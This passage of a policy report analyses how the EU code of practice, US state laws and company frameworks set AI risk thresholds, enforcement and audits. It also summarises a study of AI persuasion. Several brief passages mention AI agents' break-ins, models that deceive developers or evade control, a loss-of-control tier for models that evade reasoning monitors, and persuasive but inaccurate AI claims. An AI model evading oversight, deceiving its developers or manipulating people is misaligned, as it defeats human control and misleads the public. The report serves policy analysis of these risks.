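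The final text is a compromise. It includes rights among the five areas to examine for risks, but not among the four risks that are automatically included. When enforcement began, however, the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the other four risks that developers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A signatory whose assessment barely mentioned rights would therefore be taking a risk, although it might be able to argue that the Code allows this.

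### What a signatory promises before it proceeds

Commitment 4 of the Code governs the decision whether to go ahead. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must divide each of the four risks into "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger "defined in terms of model capabilities". In practice, a tier is a capability threshold, though signatories can add other measures, such as risk estimates or the model's tendency to misbehave. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. For risks outside the four, signatories can use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

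The Code requires signatories to define a tier that their model has not reached, which prevents them from running out of thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has only two levels for cyberattack, and GPT-6 Astra reached the higher one. A signatory that used those two levels as its tiers would have to add a third before it could assess a model like Astra under the Code.

The signatory must then explain how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why that method is good enough. It must also leave a safety margin for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the source of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, the model might improve after the tests, the testers might have failed to bring out its full ability, or users might find a way around the model's refusals.

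Under Measure 4.2, signatories promise to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the developer must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

Unlike OpenAI's framework, Measure 4.2 has no exception for when a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection. A signatory could still try to account for rivals when defining "acceptable", for instance by counting only marginal risk, but would have to justify that choice to the AI Office.

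The Code doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. Suppose that two companies each estimate a 2% yearly chance that a new model will enable someone to damage critical infrastructure. One has set its limit at 0.1% and must hold the model back. The other has set its limit at 10% and can release it. Both named the risk, wrote their criteria in advance, ran the tests and followed the result. If each model posed exactly the risk its developer tolerates, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 1% for the first company and

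1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

for the second. (This treats the years as independent.)

The 10% limit is more plausible than it looks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a framework under the Code, quotes almost exactly that figure from another publication as an example of how a developer might express its tolerance for overall risk. METR doesn't endorse the figure.

A signatory's tiers must be "appropriate", its framework must be at least state of the art, and everyone must interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. The AI Office could use any of these requirements to challenge a 10% limit, which the company would probably find hard to defend. But neither the Act nor the Code contains a figure the AI Office could cite, and a 1% limit would be much harder to challenge successfully.

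The Code does set numbers for other requirements. A signatory must protect its unreleased model weights at least against a group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. For most risks, the Code describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate. If a model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the one at Hugging Face, the developer normally has five days to report it after learning that its model was involved, or ten days if the model contributes to a death.

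These numbers cover things that a developer can control and an inspector can check. A common limit on the remaining risk would be much harder to apply, because estimates of biological risk from AI differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The drafters therefore had good reason to leave it out, but without it, the company that profits from a release also decides how much danger the public should tolerate from it.

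### One risk written out

METR's template, last updated in August 2025, shows what a signatory would actually have to write. METR warns that the Code doesn't prescribe the template's tiers and that its sample safeguards may not be sufficient. For cyber offence, the main entries would look like this:

| Part of the framework | METR's sample | What the developer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | An AI system finds flaws in power-grid networks and attacks several substations at once, causing outages of more than a week | The damage, which METR leaves as "$X billion" |
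| Tier | The model can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours | Whether eight hours is the right length, and what the next tier should be |
| Safeguards before development | Security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the weights | Whether the security is good enough |
| Safeguards before release | Identity checks for advanced cyber use, monitoring, and "best-effort" refusals and filters | How often each safeguard may fail |
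| Safety margin | An allowance for later improvements, weak testing and failed safeguards | Its size |
| Forecast | The likely dates at which the developer will pass its highest tier so far | Every date and probability |
| Acceptance | A comparison of the model's abilities with the tiers and safeguards | How much remaining risk is tolerable |

The eight-hour tier is a good example of a measurable threshold because it specifies a task length, a success rate and a human comparison. Two testers with the same challenges should therefore get similar results. The test is less clearly linked to harm. METR intends the tier to represent a model that can carry out damaging attacks at no more than the cost of hiring human experts, but isolated challenges needn't include any defenders. A signatory would have to explain why the danger begins at eight hours, and it could probably write a plausible justification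 for four or sixteen.

The safety margin gives a developer even more discretion. Suppose the length of task its models can complete doubles every four months, and it runs its full tests every four months. A model that manages four-hour tasks today could reach METR's eight-hour tier before the next test, so the developer should add its safeguards at four hours. If outsiders might double the length again with better tools, it should add them at two. Another developer with the same rate of progress could test monthly, assume that outsiders won't get more out of the model than its own tests did, and wait until about 6.7 hours (8 ÷ 2^¼). Both would be applying a reasoned margin to the same tier, but the first would add its safeguards at less than a third of the second's task length.

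The samples are also stricter for some risks than for others. For biological and chemical weapons, METR would have the developer verify that thousands of hours of attempts had failed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards in general. For cyber offence, it suggests only best efforts at refusal and filtering. The difference may well be justified, given how many people a pathogen could kill, but under the Code a developer could choose either standard for either risk as long as it explained why.

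Parts of the template show how hard the mandatory list is to follow. METR's CBRN tier leaves out radiological weapons because METR expects them to cause relatively few deaths, and nuclear weapons because AI can't supply the materials. A signatory that copied this tier would still have to cover both in its assessment, since the Code lists them. For harmful manipulation, METR offers sample safeguards but leaves the tier blank, noting that the developer should define a measurable one. A signatory will have to choose a test to fill it in, even if that test is a poor measure of how much the model could distort an election.

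After writing the framework, the developer has to apply it to each model. It reports to the AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, what would make that conclusion invalid, and how it made the decision. For each of the four risks it must also use qualified outside evaluators, unless it can't find any despite an early search or the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed. (A model that went on the market before the Code appeared can also serve as this comparison, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable.)

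The AI Office sees the full framework within five business days of its approval. The public may see only a summary. The developer has to publish this summary only as far as it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information from it. Outsiders may therefore be unable to find out how much risk a company has decided to accept.

### Enforcement since August 2026

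The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year, but it can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model even before release. However, a developer doesn't need its approval to release one.

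The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. At €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. A leading developer might still prefer that fine to a long delay, but an order to stop offering a model could cost it more. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam makes a similar point about AI systems in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), and expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year.

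The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set of requests, the AI Office asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The AI Office sent the other set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. A company can be fined for a false or misleading answer, and if an answer is inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

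The break-ins by AI agents that summer sharpened the Commission's tone. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their advanced models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what developers report, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These environments matter more than the threat of a recall, because a regulator that can't test a model can hardly dispute a developer's claim that its risks are acceptable.

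The Commission also has other sources of information. A panel of 60 independent scientists helps with enforcement, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Employees of AI companies can report problems anonymously, as the experts who drafted the Code had asked. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain if they suspect that developer of breaking the rules. But members of the public can't use the general complaints tool to object that a developer accepts too much risk, because the tool doesn't cover these duties.

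As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have fined any developer under these rules, or restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model. Four months is a short time for such an investigation, so this doesn't show that the Commission is satisfied. The easiest cases will be those in which a developer failed to follow a required step, for example by not filing a report or by disclosing an incident late. A case against a developer that followed every step but set its risk limit too high would be harder, because the Commission would have to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. The Act and the Code have so far allowed it to avoid that decision.

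## What law in the United States requires

Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI, so developers' main legal duties come from the states. A state can forbid companies to release models above some level of risk. It can also require them to publish and follow safety frameworks with thresholds, or require audits and incident reports so that outsiders learn what the companies did. Legislators in California and New York voted to forbid dangerous releases, but neither ban survived. The laws states have adopted require frameworks, reports and, in Illinois, audits.

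### Two attempts to forbid dangerous releases

California's SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. (The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of that.) Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", which meant any of these:

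- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions;
- the same amount of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

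The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. It didn't say how many deaths count as mass casualties or what probability is unreasonable. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's safety protocol with those of other developers of similarly powerful models. This would have prevented any single company from setting its own standard, but weak protocols across the industry might have lowered the standard for everyone.

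For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $500 million, the maximum penalty would have been $50 million for the first violation and $150 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages and an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*, 2024).

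New York's legislature then passed a shorter bill with the same central idea, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act. It also prohibited releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from one of the same four kinds of weapon, or from a model that committed a crime without meaningful human intervention.

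Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, only after she and the legislature agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment repealed the original text, including the ban, and replaced it with provisions closely resembling California's newer law.

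Hochul's objection has some merit. Because risk estimates vary widely, a developer can't know whether a court would later call its release unreasonable. But courts apply the same vague standard to carmakers and doctors, and without the ban, the decision about how much risk is too much goes back to the developer.

### What the current laws require

California's SB 53 became law exactly a year after the veto and has been in force since 1 January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the law adopts key elements of a report by experts the state had convened. New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53. The details below come from the statutes: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*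 (SB 315).

All three define catastrophic risk in nearly the same words. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
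- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information that people can easily find elsewhere doesn't count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price. The figures set how bad the harm must be, but none of the laws gives a number for how likely it must be before the risk is "material".

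| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | Replaced in 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Signed in July 2026, with frameworks and audits required from 1 January 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of such models who have spent over $100 million on training computation | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
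| Casualties | "Mass casualties" | At least 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Thresholds | Must test for "unreasonable risk" | Must test for "unreasonable risk" | Must describe how it "approaches" them | Must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them | Same as SB 53 |
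| Ban on release | If the risk is unreasonable | If the risk is unreasonable | None | Only without a disclosure statement | Only without a disclosure statement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly audit | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

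A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The state doesn't choose or approve the thresholds, but the definition of catastrophic risk gives an attorney general some basis for objecting to a very high one. If a developer's only cyber threshold were the ability to black out the whole country, that threshold would miss many attacks that cause more than $1 billion of damage, and the attorney general could argue that the framework doesn't comply. The attorney general would find it much harder to object if a developer picked a sensible capability and then tolerated a high chance of harm from it.

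When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and describes how far outside evaluators took part. In principle, a developer could report that the risk was high and release the model the same day without breaking these laws, as long as its own framework allowed the release.

From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will forbid large developers to operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so this licence-like requirement does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

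The revenue test excludes some developers that may matter. A start-up with $300 million in revenue could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish a framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

### A cyberattack that causes $700 million of damage

Suppose in March 2028 criminals use a frontier model to attack a regional power grid and let it run unsupervised. The attack destroys equipment and data worth $700 million, and nobody is hurt.

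Under SB 1047, this would have been a critical harm, because the target is critical infrastructure and the damage exceeds $500 million. The developer would have had to report it within 72 hours. The attorney general could then have sued, but the damage alone wouldn't have proved the release was illegal. A court would have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable given the developer's tests and safeguards.

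The original RAISE Act set the threshold for critical harm at $1 billion in damage, so this attack would have fallen short. But it also required developers to report lesser "safety incidents", such as unauthorised use of a model, if the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. An attack that did 70% of the damage needed to meet the threshold would be good evidence of that risk. The developer would also have had to consider whether it could lawfully keep offering the model.

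The three current laws probably wouldn't require the developer to report the attack. They require a report when harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which most naturally means that the harm must exceed $1 billion. But someone could argue that an attack with a real chance of causing $2 billion of damage counts even if it causes less, so a cautious developer would report it.

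Small changes to the facts make a large difference:

| | $700 million, model works alone | $1.1 billion, model works alone | $1.1 billion, criminals direct every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Critical harm, report within 72 hours | Critical harm, report within 72 hours | The same, if the model gave precise instructions |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Safety incident, report within 72 hours | Critical harm, report within 72 hours | Unclear |
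| SB 53 | Probably no report | Report within 15 days | No report |
| RAISE Act as amended, and SB 315 | Probably no report | Report within 72 hours | No report |

The last column shows the most important gap in the current definition. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a skilled criminal closely supervises doesn't qualify, however much damage it causes. The damage must also come from a single incident, so ten thousand separate attacks that each caused $1 million of damage wouldn't qualify, even though they would total $10 billion. SB 1047 counted a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure together.

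A developer must also report some events that cause no damage, such as a model deceiving the developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A loss of control without deception is reportable on its own only if it causes death or injury. SB 53 may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face, where nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The EU's code of practice does cover such breaches.

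The developer in the example would still have to take any steps its own framework requires after such an attack, and it couldn't mislead the public about the risk. Victims could also sue under ordinary law, because the state laws leave other legal duties intact. But if the developer had followed its framework and made no misleading statements, it would owe no fine under these laws. If it had left out a safeguard it promised in the framework, the highest fine for a first violation would be $1 million, or about 0.14% of the damage.

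### When a developer breaks its own framework

The strongest part of SB 53 is probably the requirement that a large developer "comply with" the framework it publishes. Before 2026, a company that broke its own safety policy mainly risked its reputation. Now California's attorney general can sue it, even if nobody has been harmed. The amended New York law and the Illinois law contain the same requirement.

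Suppose a company promises in its framework to allow 200 hours of outside testing for any model that exceeds its cyber threshold, then releases such a model after allowing only 50. The company has broken its framework and can be fined. If it also announces that it followed the framework, it has probably committed a second violation, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds. A rival that promises outside testing only "where appropriate" could release an equally dangerous model with no outside testing and probably owe no fine.

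The fine is also small for the companies involved. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Under the three laws, a developer that breaks its framework faces only a fine. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would also have let the attorney general ask a court to stop the developer. The three laws don't specify how to count violations, so an attorney general might argue that one careless release involved several.

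A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a company weaken a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the new text four weeks later. The attorney general could reply that the company must comply with the framework it has published, so the old threshold still applied when the model was released. That seems the better reading, but it only means that the company must publish the change before the release. The law makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise without telling the public, but does little else to stop it.

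Someone also has to notice the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees responsible for assessing or managing these risks if they report a violation, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. In the testing example, such an employee might well know that the testers got only 50 hours, which an outsider might not learn from the company's summary.

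### Audits and the White House accord

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law's main section, including the duty to follow its own framework.

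Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor must describe any material deviation from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

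A competent auditor should find the missing 150 hours in the testing example, though perhaps not until months after the release. But the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, so a company that follows a framework with a reckless threshold could still pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient even when the fee is fixed.

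California's SB 1047 would have required annual audits starting in 2026. A later draft of SB 53 delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final text of SB 53 did not require audits. California passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026.

The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that month that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. State law could still give parts of it legal force. For example, California could fine a company under SB 53 if the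 company promised an external auditor in its published framework and then broke that promise.

### Whether federal law will override the states

Federal law can preempt, or override, state laws, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

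The Trump administration has since tried to restrain the states without a new law from Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already preempt some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, disputes that either the president or the commission has the authority to override state AI laws. SB 53 remains in force.

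White House pressure may have helped defeat a Republican bill in Utah that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In February 2026 the White House wrote to a leader of the state's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Illinois still enacted its own bill, SB 315. Before signing it, Governor Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

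A draft House bill reported in June 2026 would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It covers developers of models above 10^26 operations and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The word "new" might leave room to argue that laws already passed would survive.

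On 19 November, the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would override state laws that protect people less than the federal law and leave more protective ones in force. If the federal deadline for incident reports were ten days, for example, it would replace California's 15 days but not the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require an annual audit by a firm the developer chooses, while the federal law required one every two years by a firm the government chooses. Someone would have to decide which requirement is more protective.

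The technology industry's main argument for preemption is that companies can't easily follow 50 sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most.

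The industry's argument is much weaker for frontier safety laws than for state AI laws in general. The main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and California, New York and Illinois use almost identical definitions. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit would have little extra to do in the other two states. The argument would be stronger if other states adopted different thresholds or definitions.

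Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he opposes a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection is strongest if Congress blocks the states without setting adequate rules of its own. A federal law that matched the strictest state requirements would leave a much smaller gap in regulation.

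Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which made a broad federal override of state AI laws less likely. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may still move faster than Congress. Trahan hadn't released the full text of the revised FRONTIER Act by the end of November. As of early December, no federal statute had displaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

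## How the law has changed company thresholds, and who should set them

Before these laws took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic each had one safety framework. Each now has a voluntary policy for the dangers it considers most serious and a separate document written for regulators. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply with SB 53. OpenAI announced its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and said that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

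### OpenAI's definition and the statute

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm. This includes the risk that a model materially contributes to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. Most of the wording matches SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), but the statute also counts serious injuries, with a threshold of "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people".

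Suppose terrorists follow a model's advice and release a toxic gas that kills 20 people and seriously injures 200. All 220 casualties count towards the statute's threshold, which is far lower than that, but only the 20 deaths count towards OpenAI's figure.

This is probably careless drafting. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says that "systemic" risks include all catastrophic risks under the California law, and its Preparedness Framework counts grave injuries. Still, an employee deciding whether a scenario belongs in the assessment may look at the number and miss the cross-reference.

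On cyberattacks, OpenAI's definition is wider than the statute's and includes models that make attacks much easier for criminals who direct every step themselves. The difference probably comes from the EU's code of practice, because OpenAI wrote one document for both laws.

The thresholds themselves changed less. OpenAI defines three tiers each for cyberattack and for weapons, and the upper two repeat High and Critical from the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The middle cyber tier usefully adds which attackers get the help ("small organizations"), which High doesn't specify.

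The larger change concerns loss of control. The Preparedness Framework mostly leaves this risk to its Research Categories, but OpenAI now has three tiers for it, most of which it calls exploratory. A model reaches the second tier if it does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning.

The top cyber tier in OpenAI's May document has the same definition as Critical, the level OpenAI assigned to Astra in September. The document therefore lacks a tier that has not yet been reached, although the EU code requires one. But the document is only the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office, so the full version may contain a fourth tier.

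### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic keeps statutory definitions out of its main policy. In version 3.4, it says it wants to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most rather than expand the policy "to address every obligation we face". In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic was concerned with events that cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 100 people would be far below that scale but still exceed California's limit, so a single definition could hardly have served both the policy and the law.

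The compliance framework covers more harms than Anthropic's main policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. At the framework's launch, Anthropic said it included tiers for evaluating models against the risks of cyberattack, all four kinds of CBRN weapon, and sabotage and loss of control by AI. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so anyone trying to predict the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview would have needed to read both documents.

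By 23 July 2026 the compliance framework also covered harmful manipulation, according to the Transparency Hub, Anthropic's summary of its safety practices (Anthropic, 2026). SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, but the EU code does, and Anthropic decided to sign the code in July 2025 (CADE, *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Anthropic probably added manipulation because of the code, though it doesn't say so.

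SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. Anthropic has chosen its compliance framework for this purpose. Its remaining promises to delay a model are in a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. California could therefore fine Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, but probably not for breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy unless the company also misled the public.

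In December 2025, Anthropic said SB 53 would ensure that developers couldn't quietly abandon their transparency commitments. Two months later, the company dropped its promise to pause. It did so openly, and the promise wasn't about transparency, so the law didn't prevent the change.

OpenAI's position is less clear, because it says the two frameworks "together describe" its practices. An attorney general could argue that both are binding. If only the legal framework is binding, California can't enforce OpenAI's promise to halt development at Critical, which appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The legal framework also omits the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when a rival does, so it is stricter in that respect.

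### Persuasion leaves the list and returns

OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework in December 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Three months later, the EU code listed harmful manipulation among its four mandatory risks. OpenAI signed the code, and in May 2026 it brought manipulation back in the Frontier Governance Framework, where the category covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

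OpenAI has brought manipulation back without thresholds. It gives the risk one short paragraph, in which it calls its approach exploratory and says the tier may change substantially. It estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but is still developing a way to assess this one. The code asks for measurable tiers for all four, so OpenAI seems to fall short of it, unless the full version includes them.

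OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release is reasonable for influence operations, because investigators can only find signs of them, such as a thousand accounts posting the same argument, once people are using the model. But a developer needs to know how persuasive a model is to decide how closely to monitor it.

Google went a little further in September 2025, when it added an exploratory threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The threshold at least describes a capability, although "substantially" could mean a shift of 5 percentage points or 50.

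None of the SB 53 scenarios listed in Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) involves manipulation, so a developer subject only to California law would have no legal reason to assess that risk.

### What a persuasion test found

OpenAI's criteria require a harm to be measurable, and researchers have since measured persuasion in some detail. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

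In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, except for the randomly chosen laypeople, whose bonus was £10. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

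Compared with the control group, AI increased agreement by about 13 points. Every group of people did worse:

| Human persuaders | Number | Increase in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

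The coached debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their own earlier conversations. The 4.1 figure comes from comparing them with AI in the same experiment, and on that basis AI's lead before coaching was 6.0. The debaters' own improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance.

AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. The models averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the team limited a model to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were almost entirely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

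In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers whose firm had collected money for the charity for years.

Most of the effect on attitudes later disappeared. When the team contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The team found no lasting effect on donations.

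The study removes one reason for leaving persuasion off a list of tracked harms. A developer could repeat a smaller version before each release, and the test is closer to the real danger than a biology quiz is, because researchers can safely measure persuasion itself on a harmless topic. Limiting the length and speed of replies could also serve as a safeguard. It reduced the effect by about 30%, although the model remained as persuasive as a coached champion and much cheaper to run.

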